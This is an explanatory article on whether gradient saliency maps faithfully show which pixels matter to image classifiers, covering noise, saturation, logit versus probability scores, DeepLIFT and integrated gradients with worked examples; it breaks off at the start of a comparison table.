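# Does a network's output score show which pixels matter? Saturation, fluctuating gradients and the choice of score in saliency maps

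## What a saliency map measures and why it is doubted

A saliency map is a picture that uses brightness to show how much each pixel of an image matters to the output of an image classifier, a neural network that sorts images into classes such as "gazelle" or "reflex camera". Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, illustrate the need for such explanations with a hypothetical medical system that predicts terminal illness. Physicians and patients need reasons for the prediction that they can understand and trust. A map can provide those reasons only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it marks the pixels on which the network's output depends, whether or not they look sensible to a person. Researchers disagree on whether the simplest kind of saliency map, the gradient map, is faithful.

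### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. This function is usually the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive z unchanged and sets a negative z to 0. Without a non-linear function between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, and the network could draw only straight boundaries between classes.

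The last layer produces one number per class, the *logit*, which can be any real number. A function called *softmax* then turns the logits z_1, ..., z_C into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_C))

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If a three-class network computes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Researchers call both the logit and the probability the *class score* and write both as S_c(x), the score of class c on image x. They do not always specify which one they mean. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods for rating pixels still generally did not clearly distinguish the two. The choice matters because a pixel can change a logit without changing the probability.

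### The gradient map

The derivative of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel's value rises and all the others stay fixed. If an increase of 0.001 in the pixel raises the score by 0.002, the derivative is about 2. A derivative of −2 means that the score falls at the same rate, and a derivative of 0 means that a tiny change in the pixel has no effect, to a first approximation. The gradient map collects these derivatives for the whole image:

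M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

Software finds the score's rate of change with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. This method, backpropagation, starts at the score and multiplies rates of change layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. At a ReLU, the rate passes through unchanged if the unit's input was positive and becomes 0 otherwise.

The use of derivatives to explain single decisions goes back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), which differentiated the class probability and worked with flowers, handwritten digits and molecules rather than photographs. Explaining a single decision can add detail that a general ranking of features lacks. In one example, the paper used measurements of 150 flowers to separate *Iris versicolor* from two related species. The derivatives showed that an *Iris setosa* was labelled "not *versicolor*"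 because its petals were smaller, while an *Iris virginica* got the same label because its petals were larger.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea over to deep image classifiers. They started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

S_c(x) = w·x + b

In a linear model, the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, and Simonyan and colleagues took the size of the weight as the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. Near a given image x_0, the score is therefore approximately w·x + b, where w is the derivative at x_0. The gradient map is this w, laid out in the shape of the image. Where a pixel had three colour values, Simonyan and colleagues kept the derivative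 of largest magnitude and ignored its sign.

They used the logit because of a companion technique, which searches for the image that gives a class the highest possible score. A class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' logits fall, and they wanted the search to concentrate on the class itself.

Early evidence showed that the maps carry real information. Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and they entered a method based on this expectation in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants draw boxes around objects. Their network had learned from class labels alone, without object positions. The method's error was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained with object positions, and 50.0 per cent for their own position-trained entry the year before. The result was partly due to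 a segmentation algorithm that used colour to spread the brightest pixels of the map over the rest of the object, so the map only had to mark part of it.

### What made people doubt it

The maps are less convincing when viewed as pictures. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, show one for a photograph of a gazelle, with bright specks scattered seemingly at random across the frame. They call the match between such maps and the regions a person would pick out "rough at best".

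A saliency map's appearance is weak evidence of its accuracy, since nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, warn that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, and may give a lower rating to a method that follows the network's behaviour more closely. So a speckled map could be an accurate picture of a network that behaves strangely.

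Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested one such map in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. Their network, a 22-layer classifier with 1,000 classes, labeled a photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels on the gradient map lay to the left of the camera or above it. To check whether the network depended on those areas, they blacked them out and ran the network again. The label stayed the same and the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. Most of the bright pixels on a new gradient map, computed for the altered image, still lay outside the camera.

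This is one photograph, although Sundararajan and colleagues report that the gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other images as well. The derivatives in the camera's map may all have been correct, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and blacking out a region is a large one. The test counts against assuming that the network needs a region to recognise the camera just because small changes there affect the score.

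### Five explanations

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, collected three earlier explanations and added a fourth. Another argument, about the choice of score, came a year later.

Smilkov and colleagues raised the possibility that the map is accurate. The scattered pixels may really be central to how the network classifies the image, and people may call them "noise" only because they are surprised to see them.

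They preferred another explanation, that the derivative is erratic. A network built from ReLUs consists of many linear pieces, and its derivative can jump where one piece meets the next. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a simple example, a single ReLU with a constant of −10. Its output is 0 for every input up to 10 and then rises one for one. Between inputs of 9.99 and 10.01, the output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the derivative jumps from 0 to 1. In a deep network, a change too faint to see can switch many ReLUs at once, so the derivative at one exact image may be an accident of that image's precise pixel values. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, therefore averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging derivatives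 over a neighbourhood, as a remedy for outliers in the training data.

Another objection to saliency maps is that they can miss a feature whose effect has saturated. The feature may have raised the score a great deal before the score levelled off, so the derivative at the image is close to 0. Baehrens and colleagues recognised this limit from the start. They drew three clusters of points in a row, with the middle one belonging to a different class from its neighbours. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the derivative there is zero in every direction, even though the point's horizontal position determines its class. They could still recover the relevant direction at a peak from second derivatives, but they conceded that the derivatives give no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat over a whole region. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues)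 and integrated gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) address saturation by comparing the image with a second, neutral one.

Kim and colleagues objected that a family of methods rested on these accounts although nobody had rigorously verified them. They argued instead that the maps are noisy because the network doesn't filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. A ReLU blocks units with negative inputs, regardless of whether they are relevant to the class. If a patch of empty background produces positive inputs in layer after layer, the gradient can pass from the score back to those pixels and give them a non-zero derivative.

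The later argument concerns the score that people differentiate. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that if a pixel raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities do not change (a property called shift-invariance), but the pixel still appears in the gradient map of any single logit. The gradient of one logit may therefore have little to do with how the network tells the classes apart.

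These accounts can all be true, and they do not all explain the same defect. Saturation explains why an object can stay dark on the map. It is less useful for explaining bright specks in an empty sky, which more likely come from erratic derivatives or unfiltered background. Srinivas and Fleuret were concerned with order instead of speckle. They wanted to know why logit gradients look as orderly as they do when nothing in the classification task requires it.

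### A network with two inputs

Saturation is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Shrikumar and colleagues use one with two inputs, i1 and i2, and the output

y = min(1, i1 + i2)

The output equals the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. A single ReLU can compute this, with h = max(0, 1 − i1 − i2) and y = 1 − h. One can think of the inputs as two parts of an object, either of which is enough for the network to recognise it. When both inputs are 1, h is 0 and the output is 1.

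| Change made | i1 | i2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise i1 slightly | 1.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower i1 slightly | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Set i1 alone to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set i2 alone to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both derivatives are 0, so the gradient map of this two-pixel image is blank. Removing one input at a time, a common alternative to derivatives, also shows no effect, because the other input keeps the output at 1. But removing both inputs reduces the output to 0.

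*Local sensitivity* is how much the score changes per unit of change in a pixel, when that change is very small. At i1 = i2 = 1, the local sensitivity to each input is 0, so the gradient map correctly shows nothing. At i1 = i2 = 0.3, the output is 0.6 and still rises with either input, so the local sensitivity to each is 1.

A pixel's *contribution* is how much of the score's difference from its value at a *reference input* a method credits to that pixel. The reference input represents the absence of any signal. For photographs it is often a black image, and here it is i1 = i2 = 0. The output is 0 at the reference and 1 at the image, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the pixels. The definition doesn't specify how to divide it, and methods differ. *Completeness* requires the shares to add up to the whole difference, so at least one must be nonzero. The blank gradient map therefore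 cannot be a complete list of contributions, although every gradient in it is correct.

The two quantities can also differ without saturation. Ancona and colleagues give a linear example, in which two investments x1 and x2 grow over ten years into a capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Each extra dollar returns 1.05 dollars in the first investment and 10 dollars in the second, so someone with a little more money to invest should put it into the second. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars came from the first and only 10,000 from the second, which is the opposite ranking. Simonyan and colleagues had used the weights of a linear model to measure importance. This is correct for deciding where the next dollar should go, but to find where the 115,000 dollars came from, each weight has to be multiplied by the amount invested.

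## The view that noisy gradient maps are accurate

The gradient map of the two-input network was blank, and every entry was correct. A speckled map could also be correct, with bright pixels wherever a tiny change really does alter the score. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that nobody can tell in advance whether the noise reflects how networks classify images or has a more superficial cause. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also called it uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the network or results from the limits of the method.

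### What the gradient has in its favour

The gradient belongs to the function that a network computes. Nobody has to choose a reference input or any other setting to obtain it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of attribution methods, lists implementation invariance among its properties: two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same gradient, however differently their designers built them. For example, these two small networks both rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and are flat everywhere else:

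ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

Both networks have a derivative of 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 2. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that several rival methods, including DeepLIFT, can give different attributions for two such networks.

The derivative is also exactly 0 for any pixel that the network ignores. A nonzero derivative therefore proves that the score depends on the pixel, but a derivative of 0 does not prove that the network ignores it, because the score may have saturated.

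Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the speckle comes from the network itself. In their account, fine-grained maps reflect sharp changes in the function the network has learned. They measure how fine-grained a map is by breaking it down into coarse and fine wave patterns and taking the average frequency:

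EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here ω is the spatial frequency and S(ω) is the share of the map's power at that frequency. Fine speckle gives a high value.

To test the idea, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their non-linear function. Some used ReLU, and others used a smoothed version, (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. The average frequency of the raw gradient maps rose with β on three image collections, one of them tested at two resolutions. In one comparison, the average frequency was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for a smoothed one, in the paper's units. Both maps were computed in the same way, so the difference must come from the networks. This is good evidence that differentiation does not add the speckle. The theory linking the function to the map is less secure because it relies on an approximation from kernel methods, and the researchers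 advise caution where that approximation conflicts with how real networks behave.

They also define an "explanation gap", the squared distance between the network's gradient and the gradient of the smoother substitute that a method implicitly explains. The raw gradient has a gap of 0 because it is compared with itself, so this result is weak evidence of its faithfulness. In practice they estimate the gap from the change in average frequency, which can miss large differences because two maps can be equally fine-grained and still mark different pixels. On the same ReLU network, integrated gradients had an estimated gap of only 0.007, compared with 0.104 for SmoothGrad, although integrated gradients measures contributions instead of local sensitivity.

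### Patterns that people cannot see

A derivative can be correct and still describe a quirk that plays no part in ordinary classification. The best evidence that the quirks matter comes from research on adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. A small change δ to the image alters the score by approximately

S_c(x + δ) − S_c(x) ≈ M_c(x)·δ

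The change of a given length that raises the score most is a faint copy of the gradient map added to the image. This change can be invisible and still have a large effect because the effects of changing many pixels add up. If each of an image's 150,528 values moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises a logit, and each derivative has size 0.01, the logit rises by about 1.5.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are sensitive to such changes because they have learned patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if the correlation survives the worst small change an adversary could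 make to each image. A useful feature that fails this condition is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor "ears" over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

Their main experiment removed the visible clues to an image's label. They altered a training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that people would still recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

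| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10 per cent. The last row is the most striking. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats. The new network could reach 43.7 per cent only by relying on the invisible alterations. In the random version, traces of visible features may have leaked into the new labels, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh that obtained a small amount of accuracy from such leakage. Leakage cannot explain the last row, because the visible features there point to the wrong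 answer.

Ilyas and colleagues apply this idea directly to saliency maps. They cite SmoothGrad as one of the methods that make explanations more readable by imposing human expectations on them, and argue that such methods hide features the network uses. They think explanations can be both readable and faithful only if the network is also trained differently. Consistent with this, networks trained to resist adversarial changes have cleaner gradient maps.

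The link between invisible features and speckled maps is still an inference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people. Gradient maps look that way too, but the resemblance doesn't show that the specks on a particular map mark such features. Some of a network's sensitivities are accidental. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature and from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. The invisible patterns may also be less meaningless to people than they seem. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

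### Scattered pixels that are enough for a decision

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for scattered pixels in unaltered images. Starting from a CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's probability for its predicted class, until only 5 per cent of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, remained. One type of network was right about 95.2 per cent of the time on full images and 94.8 per cent on these remnants. When the 5 per cent were chosen at random, its accuracy fell to chance. Four people classifying a sample of the remnants averaged 19.2 per cent accuracy.

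On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9 per cent of an image to reach 90 per cent confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object: for a traffic light they were in the sky, and for a pizza they traced the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues conclude that if a network relies on such pixels, a faithful method should mark them, even if the result looks nonsensical.

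This removes a common argument against gradient maps, that bright pixels in the background must be mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that the maps are accurate. The masking procedure keeps pixels because they preserve the network's own prediction, so the network's high accuracy on them is partly a result of how they were chosen. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the kept pixels, and these networks classified the kept pixels of test images almost as accurately as other networks classify full images. But the original network's predictions had also determined which pixels were kept in the test images, so the arrangement of those pixels could itself indicate the class.

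A set of pixels can also be enough for a decision without being what the network uses when given the whole image. Two search procedures found different sufficient sets for CIFAR-10, so there is no single correct set for a map to match. The sets were also specific to one trained network. Another copy of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8 per cent of the remnants correctly. A faithful map might therefore have to differ between copies.

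### Blacking out the area beside the camera

Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the bright areas around the reflex camera, and the network still recognised it. They concluded from this that these areas were irrelevant to the classification and that the gradient did not measure importance.

The areas had some influence. Blacking them out cut the combined probability of the other 999 classes almost by half, from 0.62 to 0.34 per cent. The effect looks smaller in the camera's own probability, which was already so close to 1 that it had little room to rise. Either something in those areas had counted slightly against "reflex camera", or the black patches counted in its favour.

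Blacking out pixels is also a far larger change than a derivative describes, and the score's slope may change along the way. Even if the score were linear, the map would not predict a fall in the score, because Sundararajan and colleagues added up the sizes of the derivatives and ignored their signs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness, one with a derivative of +2 and the other with −2. Both appear bright on the map, but blacking out both leaves a linear score unchanged.

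A pixel's brightness on a map also shows only how sensitive the score is to that pixel compared with the others. When Sundararajan and colleagues faded the photograph in from black, the average size of the derivatives was nearly zero by the time the photograph reached full brightness. A map made at that point can look busy even when no small change to the photograph has much effect on the score.

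The test therefore doesn't settle whether the map is accurate, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that the scattered pixels are central to the decision.

### A corner with no information

Kim and colleagues deliberately made part of every training image uninformative. They replaced the upper left corner of each CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random values and trained a small convolutional network on these images. It reached 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.6 per cent for the same design trained on intact images. Its gradient maps were consistently nonzero on the patch across the test images. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be inaccurate, but cautioned that this does not mean all noise is irrelevant.

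In a later comparison, they added up the absolute attribution inside the patch for each test image. Their own method, RectGrad, blocks units of low importance during the backward pass. One of its two versions assigned the least attribution to the patch, and the standard version and DeepLIFT also assigned little. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the other methods assigned it a non-trivial amount. Since SmoothGrad averages over many altered copies of an image, its result suggests that the network's response to the patch was more than an erratic derivative at one point.

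The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that are useless for the task. The map would be unfaithful only if the network did not respond to those pixels. The network evidently does respond, because if it ignored the patch, the derivatives there would be exactly 0. Kim and colleagues' own explanation, that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, also implies that the network responds to the patch. If the patch influences the score, a faithful map of local sensitivity has to show it.

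One detail makes such a response unsurprising. In the later comparison, Kim and colleagues used the same patch for all images. Consider a linear model in which p is the patch, v its weights, and x the rest of the image:

S_c = w·x + v·p + b

Because p never changes, v·p + b is constant. Training can set this constant to the right value without making v zero, because b can compensate for any v. The derivative with respect to the patch is v, which correctly predicts what would happen if someone altered the patch. Nothing in training pushed the network to ignore such a change. Fresh noise in every image would have been a harder test, because responding to it would have made the network's scores less reliable. A direct test of faithfulness would change the patch slightly after training and check whether the score moves as the derivatives predict.

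A similar effect occurs when a region is useless in one image but informative in others. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) studied images made up of blocks, with the informative block in different positions in different images. When the top block contained nothing informative, the gradients of a standard network still highlighted it, because other images in the collection had their signal there. The paper calls this "feature leakage" and counts it as a failure to mark the features that distinguish the classes. But one would also expect an accurate sensitivity map to highlight that block, since a network that has to recognise a signal there must respond to changes there even when the block is empty. The same reasoning could explain some of the specks in an empty sky, where another photograph might have had a bird.

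### Raw gradients on recent networks

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring regions. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on one such network, ResNet-50, and on seven models from the vision transformer family, which typically divide an image into patches and relate them to each other. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines, it measured the share of each map's total brightness that fell inside the outline. A random map would score 0.18. The raw gradient scored 0.44 on ResNet-50 and between 0.28 and 0.46 on the other models.

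So raw gradients are far from random on current designs, but more than half of their brightness falls outside the object. SmoothGrad raised the share inside the object only from 0.44 to 0.46 on ResNet-50, and from 0.30 to 0.40 on a standard vision transformer. No method that Nishankar and colleagues scored exceeded 0.60 on any model. Maps score higher when they agree with the object's outline, so an accurate map of a network that recognises traffic lights partly by the sky would lose points.

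## The view that a flat score hides important pixels

A gradient map can be correct about every small effect and still leave the recognised object dark because of saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a deep network can saturate as a whole, and Shrikumar and colleagues argue that single units inside it can carry information about the image while their gradient is zero.

One variable is enough to show the problem. Suppose a score depends on how strongly a feature is present, from x = 0 (absent) to x = 1 (fully present):

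f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

The slope of this function is 5·exp(−5x).

| x | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.839 |
| 0.4 | 0.865 | 0.677 |
| 0.6 | 0.950 | 0.249 |
| 0.8 | 0.982 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |

The feature raises the score by 0.993, but at x = 1 the slope is only 0.034. If we extended that slope in a straight line back to x = 0, we would expect removing the feature to lower the score by 0.034, about 3 per cent of the true drop.

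Readers use a saliency map to compare pixels, so saturation misleads them most when one feature has saturated and another has not. Suppose the score is 1 − exp(−5·x1) + 0.1·x2, and both features are fully present (x1 = x2 = 1). The first feature has added 0.993 to the score and the second 0.1, but their derivatives are 0.034 and 0.1. The map would show the weaker feature about three times as bright as the stronger one.

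A unit that has switched off can also matter. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a small network whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0, the reference, and 0.1 when both are −1. The output falls because a ReLU that is active at the reference switches off. The derivative with respect to each input is therefore 0 at −1, even though the two inputs together lowered the output by 0.4.

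### Fading photographs in from black

To find out how common saturation is in a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues tested Inception, the network that recognised the reflex camera, on thirty random ImageNet photographs. They multiplied every pixel value by a factor α, which they raised from 0 (black) to 1 (the original photograph), and followed the probability of the class that the network ranked first at α = 1. All thirty curves flattened, including those that ended well below a probability of 1. Most flattened by α = 0.2, a fifth of the original brightness.

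The obvious suspect is the softmax, because a probability has to level off as it nears 1. Its effect is easy to calculate. If z_c is the logit of class c and p_c its probability, then

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c) · A(x)

where A(x) is the average gradient of the log-odds between class c and each other class, weighted by the other classes' probabilities. For the reflex camera, with p_c = 0.9938, the factor p_c(1 − p_c) is about 0.006. It can be much smaller. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping others from copying a classifier by training on its outputs, reports a median top-class probability of 0.9996 for a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image collection. On CIFAR-10 the median for a smaller network was above 0.99999. The factor is then about 0.0004 in the first case and below 0.000001 in the second.

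If the softmax were the only cause, differentiating the logit would solve the problem. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying from several kinds of data when some are missing, uses the predicted class's logit rather than the negative logarithm of its probability, because the gradient of the negative logarithm shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident.

But the logits in Inception also flattened, as did the layers below them. In the deepest layer they examined, which has 50,176 units, Sundararajan and colleagues compared the pattern of activity for the dimmed photograph with the pattern at full brightness. The cosine distance between them, which is 0 when two patterns are proportional, was below 0.01 once α passed 0.6. Switching from probabilities to logits therefore removes one source of flatness but leaves another inside the network.

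Saturation in the softmax is also less harmful than saturation inside the network. The factor p_c(1 − p_c) is the same for every pixel, so it dims the whole map evenly, and the usual rescaling for display undoes this. Saturation must flatten the response to some features more than to others to hide an object relative to its background, and this can happen only inside the network.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients flatten only after the network has learned the features well and the image lies far from the boundary between classes. This would explain how Inception can be both accurate and heavily saturated, even though flat gradients hinder learning.

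The curves are less direct evidence about individual pixels. The slope of such a curve is a sum over all pixels:

dS_c(αx)/dα = x_1·∂S_c/∂x_1 + x_2·∂S_c/∂x_2 + ...

The derivatives on the right are those at the dimmed image αx. Their sum can be zero because every derivative is zero, or because positive and negative terms cancel. For example, the score S = x1/(x1 + x2) depends only on the ratio between two pixels. If both pixels have the value 1, the score is 0.5 at any brightness above black. The scaling curve is flat, but the derivatives are +0.25 and −0.25, so neither pixel has saturated. A network that recognises dim photographs as well as bright ones would produce flat curves for the same reason. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves find it natural that Inception tolerates changes in brightness, because its training images presumably included some dark ones.

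Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, give an example. They faded in a photograph of a harvester and followed its logit in Inception-v3, a later version of the network. The logit was nearly constant after the first third of the path, but the size of its gradient stayed well above zero.

The camera photograph shows more clearly that important pixels can fade from the map. At low values of α, when the derivatives were largest, the brightest pixels on its gradient map were on the camera. As α rose, the area above the camera became more important, which is what we would expect if the response to the camera saturated first.

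### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces the slope at the image with an average slope between the reference input and the image. It runs the network on both inputs and records the activation of every unit each time. If a unit t has activation t⁰ on the reference input, its *difference from reference* is

Δt = t − t⁰

DeepLIFT divides the difference in the score among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's difference among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. The shares must add up to the difference at every step, so the final contributions are complete.

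To pass the shares down, it uses *multipliers*. If C is the contribution of a unit x to a unit t, the multiplier is

m(x, t) = C / Δx

A multiplier resembles a derivative, but it describes a change of finite size. Multipliers also combine across layers by a chain rule. If x affects z through several units y_1, y_2 and so on, then

m(x, z) = m(x, y_1)·m(y_1, z) + m(x, y_2)·m(y_2, z) + ...

This lets DeepLIFT work back from the score to the pixels in a single pass, as backpropagation does. It then calculates each pixel's contribution as the pixel's multiplier times its difference from reference.

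The multiplier for a weighted sum is just the weight. For a non-linear unit with one input x and one output y, such as a ReLU, the *Rescale rule* sets it to

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

If Δx is close to zero, this ratio becomes numerically unstable, and DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead.

In the two-input network, y = 1 − h and h = max(0, u), where u = 1 − i1 − i2. Going from the reference (0, 0) to the image (1, 1) lowers u from 1 to −1 and h from 1 to 0. The Rescale rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, where the derivative at the image is 0. The weight from i1 to u is −1, and so is the weight from h to y, so the multiplier from i1 to y is

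(−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5

Since i1 has changed by 1, its contribution is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for i2, and the two contributions add up to the output's rise of 1.

The Rescale rule also removes the jump at the ReLU with a constant of −10. At an input of 10.01, the output is 0.01. Gradient times input, a common variant of the gradient map, multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. It gives 10.01 to the input and −10 to the constant, while the Rescale rule gives 0.01 to the input and nothing to the constant.

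Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining logits, because completeness can give odd attributions for probabilities. They consider a logit x1 + x2 and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid, the two-class form of the softmax. At the reference (0, 0) the probability is 0.5, so it can rise by at most 0.5, and completeness divides that rise between x1 and x2. If x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, x1 gets the full 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, although x1 now adds twice as much to the logit.

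Their test on simulated DNA has an advantage over tests on photographs because the researchers chose which features define the classes. In the 2016 paper, they trained a network to recognise sequences of 200 letters that contained both GATA and CAGATG. On the sequence they show, DeepLIFT assigned large scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. This supports their view, but it is a single example. In a similar simulation a year later, both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally missed one of two required patterns. Shrikumar and colleagues corrected this by adding a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates positive and negative contributions.

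### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use ordinary derivatives but compute them at many points. They draw a straight line from a reference input x′ to the image x, and average each pixel's derivative along it. The contribution of pixel i is this average multiplied by the change in the pixel:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

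The average slope of 1 − exp(−5x) between x = 0 and x = 1 is 0.993, so the feature is credited with the whole rise in the score.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, adding up every pixel's derivative multiplied by (x_i − x′_i) gives the rate at which the score changes with α. Adding these rates from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change:

IG_1(x) + IG_2(x) + ... = S_c(x) − S_c(x′)

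In practice, a sum over m points replaces the integral:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · [sum over k = 1, ..., m of ∂S_c(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i]

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the true difference. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is too far from that difference. For 1 − exp(−5x), five points give 0.578 instead of the correct 0.993 because they miss most of the steep part near 0, while fifty points give 0.944.

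On the two-input network, both inputs equal α along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the first half of the line, the output rises with either input and both derivatives are 1. After α = 0.5, the output stays at its maximum and both derivatives are 0. Each derivative averages 0.5 along the line, so each input receives an attribution of 0.5, as with DeepLIFT.

In the original 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the gradient at the image on 100 ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. In 82 of them, integrated gradients placed a larger share of the attribution inside the box. The average difference was 8.4 percentage points. They had selected photographs for which blacking out the box sharply lowered the score, so the network depended on the object. But they also point out that the object's surroundings can matter, as with a leaf under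 a butterfly.

Their clearest example comes from a language model. Given the words "the shareholders claimed more", the model assigned "than" a probability of 0.53. Integrated gradients attributed 0.66 to "more" and smaller positive or negative amounts to the other words, for a total of about 0.53. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009. Since "than" often follows "more", the plain gradient was almost certainly a poor guide to which words led to the prediction.

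Integrated gradients can remove the effect of a plateau without removing noise, so dealing with saturation does not guarantee a cleaner-looking map. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) trained a network on a function that rises and then stays flat, and added noise to the input. Integrated gradients still assigned importance on the flat part, as intended, but also assigned it to the noise.

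### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. They considered two requirements fundamental.

*Sensitivity* requires that if the image and the reference input differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The gradient violates sensitivity on 1 − ReLU(1 − x), because the output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the derivative at x = 2 is 0. Any complete method satisfies it, because the method must attribute the whole difference in score to the only feature that changed.

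The other requirement is implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function's derivatives, but DeepLIFT does not, as these two networks show:

A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks give the same output as each other for every input. Both outputs rise from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

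| Method | Network | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
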